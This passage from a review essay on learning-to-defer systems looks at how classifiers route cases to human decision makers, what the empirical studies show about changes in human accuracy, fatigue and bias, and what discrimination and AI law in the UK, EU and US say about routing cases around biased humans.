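For fraud detection, Alves and colleagues built FiFAR, a dataset of a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depends on the details of the application and often on a fraud model's score, and some analysts are more likely to wrongly reject older customers. The decision makers that Madras and colleagues simulated were much more like the classifier, so they may have agreed with it more than a person would. Researchers can use FiFAR to test whether a system finds the analysts who are unfair to older customers,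 but not to learn how common such analysts are in practice. *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, a later paper by Alves and colleagues, calls the high cost of obtaining experts' decisions the primary challenge in training and evaluating these systems.

Banks and courts have the opposite problem. They already record a human decision on every case, but they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid or a detained defendant would have offended if released. These are the people a biased lender or judge is most likely to have wronged.

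## Does the decision maker behave the same once cases are routed?

Even a complete record of someone's past decisions describes how they decided before a classifier began choosing their cases. A deferral rule is based on the assumption that the record still applies afterwards. In the system loss, the decision maker's error on a case doesn't depend on which other cases the classifier passes on, how many there are or what the decision maker knows about the process.

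Suppose a radiologist has misread 20% of one kind of scan in the past, and the classifier misreads 25%. Passing 100 of these scans to the radiologist should prevent five mistakes. But if the radiologist misreads 30% when the classifier chooses which scans to pass on, passing 100 adds five mistakes instead.

Rejecting also changes what the radiologist sees, and could raise the error rate just as much. But only a deferring classifier chooses cases using an estimate of the radiologist's accuracy, which the change can make inaccurate. Its whole advantage over a rejecting classifier comes from that estimate. Tests of either kind of classifier can mislead if they combine its answers with decisions people made before it existed.

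### When most of the passed cases are alike

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked whether classifiers pass people a lopsided mix of cases, and whether such a mix changes how people decide. They compared three strategies. The first is rejection, which passes on the cases where the classifier is least confident. The second compares the classifier's confidence with a model of human error, and the third uses the loss that Mozannar, Lang and colleagues proposed in 2023.

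All three strategies sent the human far more than a proportionate share of the rarer class. In a set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images came from patients with a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, choosing scans at random would send the human about 10% of these patients' scans. The rejecting strategy sent 48% of them, and the two deferring strategies sent 46% and 38%.

This alone doesn't make the passed cases lopsided. If 32 of 1,000 new patients have a collapsed lung, the 100 passed scans would include 12 to 15 of theirs, a more even mix than in the hospital's scans as a whole. The mix becomes lopsided when a class is rare in the training data but common in use. Pesenti and colleagues created this mismatch in three other datasets by removing training examples of one class. With pictures of galaxies, that class's share of the passed cases rose from about half to about 90% under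 the rejecting strategy and the 2023 loss, and from 46% to 67% under the third method. With tweets, it rose from about half to between 89% and 93% under all three methods.

They then tested the effect on people. They recruited 300 participants online and kept the 226 who left the browser tab at most once. Each participant classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, after reading that an AI model had judged it safer or better to involve a human on these images. One group saw 75 of each kind, one saw 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth, and one saw the reverse. All three groups' images came from the same two pools, and nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

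| Images shown | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy | Share of answers that were "non-smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% | 43% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% | 53% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% | 61% |

(The two approximate figures and the last column follow from the other accuracies.)

People were less accurate on whichever kind of galaxy was more common, by about 10 percentage points for smooth galaxies and 13 for non-smooth ones, and both drops were statistically significant. They were somewhat more accurate on the rarer kind, although the gain for smooth galaxies could be chance. With the two kinds weighted equally, accuracy was 72% to 75% in every group. So a lopsided mix mostly changed which mistakes people made, and overall accuracy fell because they made more mistakes on the kind they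 saw most.

Two known effects could explain a change like this, and they predict opposite results. The prevalence effect, seen in airport screening and mammography, is that people miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. It predicts lower accuracy on the rarer kind, which is not what happened. The test-taker's effect is that people expect a fairly even mix of answers and start to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row.

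The last column of the table fits the second explanation. At the balanced group's error rates, participants who saw mostly smooth galaxies would have answered "non-smooth" 33% of the time, and those who saw mostly non-smooth ones 73%. They actually gave that answer 43% and 61% of the time, both closer to an even split.

Pesenti and colleagues' own evidence for this explanation is weaker. In an exploratory analysis, they looked at participants' switches from one answer to the other. In the lopsided groups, a switch was less likely to be right after a longer run of identical answers, but the balanced group did not show this decline. However, long runs usually consist of the more common answer, so the switch that ends one is usually to the rarer answer. In the mostly smooth group, about 20% of "non-smooth" answers were right, compared with about 98% of "smooth" answers. Switches would therefore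 be less accurate after long runs even if nobody had started to doubt themselves.

The change in accuracy is better established than its cause, but it was measured in lay people doing an unfamiliar task without feedback. A radiologist who knows how rare a disease is might not expect an even mix of cases. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the cases passed to them may be unevenly distributed, or building the effect into the deferral method, but they tested neither.

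If the effect carries over to professionals, it matters for fairness as well as accuracy. The decision maker's false positive rate would rise when most of the cases passed to them are actually negative, and their false negative rate would rise when most are actually positive. A system that met equalized odds based on the decision maker's past decisions could then fail to meet it in use.

### What people know about the hand-over

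Knowing that a classifier has passed them a case may also change how people decide. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with 198 online participants, who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each participant judged 80 photographs that a classifier had passed to them, 20 with each of four messages.

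Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think people may have inferred that these photographs were difficult and concentrated harder. Messages that included the classifier's own prediction lowered accuracy on average, because wrong predictions misled people more than correct ones helped.

A gain of 3.5 points is small but can change who should decide. If the classifier were correct on 60% of a certain kind of photograph, the best rule would pass those photographs to people who see the message but leave them to the classifier when people don't see it. For a deferral rule, the same person with and without the message is in effect two decision makers, and data on how one performs may not describe the other.

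*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a deferral rule that chooses both an expert and what extra information to give that expert, since the same information may help one expert much more than another. The rule still assumes that each expert responds to given information in a fixed way.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. A study of clinicians found a much less welcome effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure described in written cases. An AI model estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and a patient could have several of these at once.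 For 134 of the clinicians, the system hid the model's wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

On the conditions where the model abstained, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Their false positive rate was nearly the same, at 41% when the model abstained and 40% without AI. Some may have taken an abstention as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions with a visible prediction.

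That second possibility would not arise in a system that passes on whole cases without any predictions. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed. Among the 78 clinicians in the whole study who had used decision-support software before, missed treatments rose by 2 points, compared with 13 among the rest. The effect might therefore fade with experience, although Jabbour and colleagues didn't test that difference statistically.

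Other evidence is more favourable to routing. In an experiment with 196 people, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023, *Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people performed better and were more satisfied with the task when an AI model delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task.

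Pesenti and colleagues report that the comparison group received randomly chosen cases. Some of the gain may therefore come from people receiving cases that suited them, which deferring should achieve even if their behaviour doesn't change. Any gain from self-efficacy would be a real change in behaviour, but it would make the old record underestimate people's performance rather than overestimate it.

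Abstaining does not necessarily make people think less of a system. In *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), 108 people labeled short product descriptions with help from fictitious software. They rated software that abstained on ambiguous descriptions about as competent and trustworthy as software that always suggested a label.

### Drift over a day or a week

A decision maker's accuracy also changes over time, which researchers call drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A deferral rule fitted to the average of the two would send the radiologists too few cases in the early morning and too many in the late morning.

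Mou and colleagues replace the person's average accuracy in the deferral rule with the person's current accuracy, which they tried to learn in two ways. One trains a separate deferral output for each position in a session, such as the tenth image. The other trains a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. Its inputs include whether the person was right on the most recent deferred case with a known outcome.

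The table compares ordinary deferring with the recurrent version on two tasks.

| Task | How the simulated person's accuracy changes | Ordinary deferring | Deferring that tracks drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | Collapses late in the session | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Everyday images | Drops briefly, then recovers | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Everyday images | Improves, then declines somewhat | 93.9% | 94.8% |
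| Hate speech | Declines steadily | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech | Improves, then tires | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Hate speech | Improves with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day, the average AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84 in one version and from 0.77 to 0.81 in another.

Mou and colleagues chose cases where drift was strong. Of 2,571 real annotators, 18 had accuracy that fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session, and the patterns for everyday images come from three of those 18. When they replayed these three annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), though the smallest could be due to chance. For the X-rays, they took the timing of fatigue from a study of trainee radiologists' reports and exaggerated the swings. They describe the result as a stress test.

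Most of the gain came from learning when the person usually does badly, rather than from following the person's latest results. Withholding all feedback lowered accuracy on the everyday images by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern, but it still added at most about 0.6 points in the reported cases.

The simulated people's accuracy also depended only on the time, so their error rate at any moment was the same for every case. The best rule is therefore Chow's, with *c* set to the current error rate. These experiments show the value of a confidence threshold that changes over time, but not how well a system could adapt to a person who, for example, becomes harsher towards one group when tired.

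### When passing a case causes the fatigue

Drift of this kind happens whatever the classifier does, but the classifier helps to cause fatigue from workload. The standard deferral rule assumes that passing one case to the human doesn't change the loss on any other. That assumption fails if each passed case tires the human a little.

Suppose a doctor errs on 10% of the first 50 scans she reads in a day and 30% of the rest. The classifier errs on 20% of the 50 scans that arrive in the morning and 40% of the 50 that arrive in the afternoon. A rule that considers each scan separately sends all 100 to the doctor, because she is always more accurate than the classifier, and she makes 20 mistakes. A rule that accounts for her workload leaves the morning scans to the classifier, which makes 10 mistakes, and sends the afternoon scans to the doctor, who is still fresh and makes 5. The total falls to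 15 mistakes, and the doctor reads half as many scans.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) train a system called FALCON to plan in this way. FALCON receives the current case and a count of the cases it has passed to the human in the session. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct final decision and a penalty if the human's total workload falls outside set limits. To reach a coverage of about 40%, for instance, the developers require it to pass between 55% and 65% of cases.

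The humans were simulated, and their accuracy rose during a short warm-up and then fell as they tired. In the test with 100 categories of everyday images, their accuracy started at 70% to 90%, peaked at 80% to 100% and declined towards 40% to 50% over sessions of 200 images. The classifier alone was right 65% of the time, so the simulated humans were more accurate than the classifier when fresh but less accurate once exhausted.

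FALCON was more accurate than four existing deferring methods at every level of coverage, both on this dataset and on three others (emotions in photographs, colon tissue and mouse bone). It was still more accurate when Zhang and colleagues tested it on fatigue patterns that weren't used in training. But the new patterns were variations on the same curve, and the competing methods assume that people's accuracy is constant, so the comparison favours FALCON. The simulation also assumes that people's mistakes don't depend on the difficulty of the case and that people recover only between sessions. A hospital whose doctors recover during breaks would need a different model of fatigue.

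### When a biased decision maker improves

A problem that is harder to correct arises when deferring works as intended and keeps a group's cases away from a decision maker who judges them badly. Suppose a judge's record shows a 40% error rate on group B's cases and the classifier errs on 30%, so the classifier keeps all of them. After a training course, the judge would err on only 15%. But the judge no longer decides group B's cases, so there is no new evidence to change the 40% estimate, and the system makes 30 mistakes per 100 cases when it could make 15.

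The opposite mistake, relying too much on the judge, is easier to correct. If the judge gets worse at cases that the classifier still passes to them, the new errors will appear in the record, as long as someone eventually learns the right answers. The record will not reveal that the rule relies on the judge too little. That can happen even if the judge has not changed, because an unlucky run in a small initial sample can make a good decision maker look worse than the classifier, and nothing corrects the estimate afterward.

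A rejecting classifier doesn't have this problem, because it keeps passing group B's uncertain cases to the judge regardless of the judge's record. Evidence of the judge's improvement would accumulate, but the rule wouldn't use it.

Retraining on the system's own data doesn't help, because that data lacks the decisions that would show the change in the decision maker's behavior. In a research poster, the fraud-detection software company Feedzai (2022) raised a related concern that people may change how they decide in response to the assignment system itself.

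Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their system has the same problem. It learns whether the person was right only on the cases it passes to them, and it keeps using the last result until it passes another. It can predict a recovery that happens every day after lunch, because that pattern is in the training data, but it can't detect a one-off improvement in someone it rarely passes cases to.

A possible remedy is to pass a case occasionally to gather evidence, as the method in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* does by sometimes choosing at random. Suppose group B has 1,000 cases a month and the classifier passes a random 2% of them to the judge. After five months, the judge will have decided 100 cases. If the judge hasn't improved, the judge will have made about 10 more mistakes on them than the classifier would have. If the judge's error rate is now 15%, the measured rate will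 probably be between 8% and 22%, clearly below the classifier's 30%. Passing all of the group's cases to the judge would then prevent 150 mistakes a month.

Gathering this evidence puts some members of group B at risk, because their cases go to a judge with a poor record on that group. A court could avoid this by having the judge review old cases with known answers, or cases where the classifier's decision will stand. But people may decide differently when they know their answer will have no effect, so the results might not apply to cases the judge actually decides.

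Even evidence from real cases comes from the old arrangement, in which the judge decides 20 of group B's cases a month. Passing on all 1,000 would change the workload and the mix of cases, so the judge's error rate might not stay at 15%. Raising the share in steps and measuring the error rate again at each one would be safer.

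## Is it lawful and legitimate to route cases around a biased human?

An abstention rule can be accurate and up to date but still unlawful. Discrimination law limits how far an organisation may treat people differently by race or sex, and data protection law limits which decisions it may leave to software. The main legal question about a rejecting classifier is whether its neutral rule burdens some groups more than others. A deferring classifier is legally riskier because it may use a person's group to decide whether a human sees their case.

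### Rejecting under UK discrimination law

*Unequal Uncertainty* analyses uncertainty-based abstention under the law of the United Kingdom, apparently for the first time. Its set-up differs slightly from the two-stage system in that a human decides every case and normally sees the classifier's prediction, but the software hides predictions that are too uncertain. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is highest at a score of 0.5, so a threshold on entropy works like Chow's rule. For example, a threshold of 0.72 hides predictions with scores between 0.2 and 0.8.

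The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. The paper concludes that an uncertainty threshold probably doesn't do this. UK courts have generally treated using a stand-in for a characteristic as direct discrimination only if the two match exactly, as pregnancy matches being female, whereas uncertainty also depends on data quality and model fit.

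Indirect discrimination is the more plausible claim. It means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good enough justification. Suppose a lender's classifier refers 10% of white applicants and 30% of black applicants to loan officers, because it has less data on black applicants. A black applicant who sued would have to identify the rule, which here is the uncertainty threshold, and then show that it put black applicants at a disadvantage. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that a longer wait and a less consistent process are enough to show this. Her case would be stronger if the uncertainty came from poor calibration that the lender could have fixed.

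The lender could still win by showing that the rule was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but the lender would need evidence that loan officers make fewer mistakes on these cases. It would also have to explain why it didn't choose a less discriminatory alternative. The paper suggests recalibrating the classifier, setting different thresholds for different groups, or showing the officer the prediction with a warning.

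This test is awkward for a lender that rejects, because such a lender can build its rule without any data on its loan officers and so may not know whether passing cases to them reduces mistakes. A lender with the data needed for deferring could answer the question, though the answer might count against it.

Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality in advance. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. The duty covers a public body's functions generally, so a body that passes cases to its staff has good reason to check their decisions for bias too.

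### When the rule uses a person's group

*Unequal Uncertainty* treats learning to defer as another name for abstention, and its legal analysis covers only rules based on uncertainty. A rule fitted to the human's errors is more open to a claim of direct discrimination.

In the earlier example with four blocks of cases, the best rule passes the human only the group A cases that the classifier is unsure about, because the human is much better than the classifier on those and worse on group B's unsure cases. Two people with the same score then get different decision makers because they belong to different groups.

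Discrimination law compares the person in group B with a similar person in group A, who gets a human and a much lower chance of error. The organisation could answer that a human would have been more likely to get the group B person's case wrong, but that does not change the comparison. If a court accepted that she was treated less favourably because of her race, the aim of reducing errors would not excuse the organisation because, as the judge Lady Hale put it, "however benign the motives of the people involved, the law admits of no defence".

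The Equality Act makes some exceptions. It allows an organisation to justify direct discrimination by age, so a rule that kept young defendants away from a judge who was unreliable with them would be easier to defend than one based on race. The Act also permits "positive action", meaning proportionate steps to help a disadvantaged group overcome its disadvantage. Keeping a group away from a biased reviewer might qualify, but a court could reasonably ask why the organisation hadn't retrained or replaced the reviewer, which would help the same people without sorting anyone by race.

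Separate thresholds for each group have the same problem, because they use the protected characteristic openly. *Unequal Uncertainty* suggests that they may be a less discriminatory alternative to a single threshold, but a lender that adopted them to avoid a claim of indirect discrimination could face a claim of direct discrimination instead.

Leaving race out of the inputs may not be enough. If a loan officer makes more mistakes with black applicants, a gate trained to predict those mistakes will use anything that correlates with being black, such as a postcode. The legal scholars Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that an algorithm can discriminate directly if it relies heavily enough on such proxies. *Unequal Uncertainty* accepts this in principle but considers uncertainty too loosely connected to race or sex to qualify. The proxy argument would be stronger against a deferral gate,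 because the gate has learned the officer's different treatment of the group.

American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, which is the unequal effect of a neutral rule. Since 1991, federal law has banned employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. When a government body classifies people by race, courts require a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored rule. A public hospital that used a patient's race to choose between a doctor and a classifier would have to meet that standard.

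The best defence of such a rule is that it favours nobody, because it sends every case to whoever is more likely to be right and considers group only because the human's accuracy depends on it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016), finding that COMPAS's scores were more accurate because they took the defendant's sex into account. But the defendant's objection concerned due process rather than equal treatment, and American courts are generally stricter about race than about sex.

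Developers can reduce the risk by using group membership only in training, as in the fairer methods that Keswani and colleagues proposed. The rule then treats two people with the same recorded features alike, although it may still rely on features that stand in for race.

### Decisions that no human makes

When a classifier in a two-stage system decides a case itself, no human takes part. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans such decisions if they have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The EU is revising the GDPR, but the changes are not yet law. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member governments had agreed their position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the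 other EU institutions come next.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has already replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with new rules, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, summarises the change as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now generally let software make a significant decision alone, provided it informs the person and lets them make their case, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

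The old restrictions still largely apply to sensitive data, which include ethnicity and health but not sex or age. Software may make a significant decision alone using such data, even in part, only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A hospital classifier that reads scans always uses health data, so this restriction would probably cover every diagnosis it made alone. A lender whose deferral rule used ethnicity might also fall under it, though the lender could argue that ethnicity determined only who made the decision. That argument wouldn't work for the rule that Charusaie and Samadi derived, because the classifier's own thresholds also differ by group.

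The right to human intervention creates a problem specific to deferring. The right belongs to people whose cases the classifier decided itself, and it may have kept those cases because the human judges their group badly. Someone in group B who exercised the right could end up in front of the reviewer the classifier had kept her case from. The law doesn't require the usual reviewer to hear these appeals, so an organisation could send them to someone with a better record with that group.

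An organisation can also avoid these safeguards by involving a human in every decision, as long as the involvement is "meaningful". The Act leaves ministers to specify what counts as meaningful. *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that this exemption rewards organisations for adding reviewers who approve whatever the software suggests. Reviewers who do intervene may bring in their own biases, which exposes the organisation to claims of indirect discrimination. The paper suggests recording whether the reviewer agreed with each prediction and why.

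### The EU's AI Act

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act affect routing, and one of them makes it easier to measure bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, added Article 4a, which allows organisations to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. An earlier provision covered only the providers of high-risk systems, but the new one also covers organisations that use such systems, on the reasoning that their actions can cause bias too. A lender could therefore arguably use data on applicants' ethnicity to check how its loan officers treat the cases passed to them.

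The organisation must show that it couldn't correct the bias well enough with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It may not share the sensitive data, and it must delete them when it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. Developers could meet these conditions while auditing reviewers or training a gate. A rule that needed every new applicant's ethnicity would fit them poorly, because the correction would never be finished.

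The other provision, *Article 14*, concerns human oversight. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. They don't have to review every case, so a classifier could still decide some alone, as long as a person could overturn its decisions. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on software, but it contains no comparable requirement about their own biases.

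These oversight duties do not yet apply. The July regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

### Protection from bias or denial of a hearing

A deferral rule that routes cases around a biased human withholds human judgment from the people whom that human has judged least accurately. People who agree on the error rates can still disagree about whether this is fair.

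The argument for the rule is that a hearing has little value if the judge won't listen. If the judge is less accurate than the classifier for a group, holding hearings leads to more wrongful detentions in that group, or more wrongful releases that harm others.

Yet besides producing a correct answer, a hearing lets a person explain a gap in the record, ask for mercy and know who is responsible for the result. If only group B loses this, its members may see the process as second-class, however accurate it is. Routing also makes it easier for a court or hospital to keep a biased person in the job, since the bias no longer shows up in the error rate. These objections are strongest where law or custom promises everyone a hearing, as in a criminal court, and weak for a queue of chest scans, where the patient never meets the radiologist.

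### How much human judgment adds

The dispute depends partly on whether human judgment improves decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and they often overrode it. By law, they were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial.

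Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers extrapolated from the results of judges with different release rates to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given score had gone free.

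Judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random choice.

The skilled judges resembled the others in age, politics, experience and other background characteristics, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both kinds of judge used the recorded facts in much the same way, so the difference seems to lie in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Less skilled judges also became harsher with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been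 arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a human reviewer corrects a program's mistakes, but weaker evidence about reviewers in general. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites the study as evidence about lenders, but the study covered only bail judges in one city. Those judges also saw the recommendations they overrode, whereas a judge in a two-stage system would decide without one.

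The variation between judges matters as much as the average. As with the radiologists earlier, a rule fitted to the average judge would waste the skill of the few good ones. Fitting a rule to each judge would require identifying the good ones from their decisions, since skill is hard to predict from a judge's background. As an alternative, Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the less skilled judges to focus on the facts that the skilled ones use.

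### Should the human know?

A record of an employee's mistakes is personal data, so in the EU and the UK an employer that uses it to fit a routing rule generally has to tell the employee. Telling them is also useful, because someone who doesn't know that the rule treats them as biased can't try to improve or point out that the estimate of their bias rests on only 50 cases.

A secret estimate of bias could also threaten judges' independence, because whoever controls the rule could take cases away from judges whose decisions they disliked. But publishing the estimates would put pressure on judges to decide like their colleagues. Since 2019, French law has made it a crime to reuse judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide. A rule fitted to individual judges would be hard to reconcile with that law.

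The main argument for secrecy is that people may behave differently once they know. A judge who learned that their past decisions were harsh towards group B might become lenient towards it, which would make the rule out of date. But the organisation could measure the judge's decisions again, and if the judge had become fairer, the rule would no longer be needed.

### Who waits

People whose cases go to a human usually have to wait. When a classifier rejects, under-represented groups often wait longest. When it defers in a way that avoids a reviewer's bias against group B, members of group B get an immediate answer from the classifier, while members of group A wait for the reviewer.

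Developers can include the delay in the hand-over cost *h*, but if they use a single value, they count every wait as equally bad. A week's wait may be harmless for a routine scan but may keep a defendant in jail. If waiting also harms poorer people more, developers would have to vary *h* between people and would need to know who was poor.

### Warnings that leave the human in charge

The alternatives to routing leave the human in place and try to improve the decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* favours "selective friction", in which the human always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. Everyone then goes through the same process and no information is lost. The paper considers this easier to justify under the Equality Act than abstention, but says it is not known whether selective friction leads to better decisions.

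However, a flag works poorly with a biased human. Suppose the classifier predicts, with low confidence, that an applicant from group B will repay. A prejudiced loan officer can then cite the flag as a respectable reason to refuse. The paper calls this the most troubling scenario and acknowledges that friction could harm the groups it is meant to protect. If these refusals followed a pattern, the flag could itself amount to indirect discrimination.

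In *Loomis*, the court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores if the scores came with five written warnings. One was that some studies had questioned whether the tool disproportionately classified minority offenders as high-risk. *Unequal Uncertainty* gives two reasons to doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical: judges have little ability to evaluate the tool, and they tend to stay close to a number they have already seen.

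That tendency could also restrain a harsh judge. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, if a released person reoffends, the decision to release them may be easier to defend if the judge was following a recommendation. A classifier that abstains loses this influence over the cases it passes on.

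### Explaining bias

Another idea is to show people where bias might enter. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans without professional expertise to grant or deny parole based on profiles drawn from COMPAS data. The researchers copied each criminal history across black and white men and women, so that every group was equally likely to reoffend. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with simulated AI advice, and some with both the advice and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

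The table shows the average gap in a participant's accuracy between groups, in percentage points. The last column shows the calculated gap that chance alone would produce in someone who had a 60% chance of being right about each person.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 60% | 27 | 24 | 27 |
| With AI advice | 16 | 59% | 17 | 17 | 19 |
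| With advice and bias chart | 32 | 60% | 11 | 11 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer. The gaps shrank, and most of the differences were statistically significant. But participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as without it, and chance gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows. With eight decisions, one extra mistake about a black candidate changes the gap by 25 points, compared with about 6 points with 32. The reported gaps are no larger than unbiased people would show by chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers wouldn't matter, but this calculation suggests they could explain the whole result.

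The chart also described the AI's bias rather than the participant's, so the study does not show whether telling people about their own bias makes them fairer. An organisation would want to know that before choosing an explanation over routing.

### Correcting the answer afterwards

A human can be biased and still know something useful. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster who tracks daily changes in temperature well but always predicts too high. An ordinary deferral rule might never consult this forecaster, but the paper's system learns the error and subtracts it.

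Before each consultation, the system chooses an expert, who can be a person or another model, and fixes a formula for correcting the expert's answer. The correction depends on how far that answer is from the system's own prediction. After seeing the true outcome, the system updates the formula. Early corrections are often poor and can make a useful expert look worthless, so the system allows for this when choosing an expert. On four sets of test data, its total cost, including consultation fees, was lower than that of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

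Everyone's case could still be heard by a human if the system corrected a biased human's estimates instead of routing cases around them. Suppose a loan officer ranks applicants from group B well but overestimates each one's risk of default by 10 points. Subtracting 10 points would preserve the ranking, which routing around the officer would discard. But the correction would still treat applicants differently by group, so it raises the same question of direct discrimination as a deferral rule.

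Montreuil and colleagues designed the method for numerical answers. A yes or no leaves much less to correct, because software can only accept, reverse or ignore it. Ignoring it has the same result as letting the classifier decide, but the person has still attended a hearing that couldn't affect the outcome.

The method also requires observing the true outcome of every case, which is impossible when a bank refuses a loan or a judge detains a defendant. And it assumes that consulting an expert doesn't affect the outcome, as a forecast doesn't affect the weather. A loan officer who discovered that software was subtracting 10 points from every estimate for group B could start adding 10 to those estimates.
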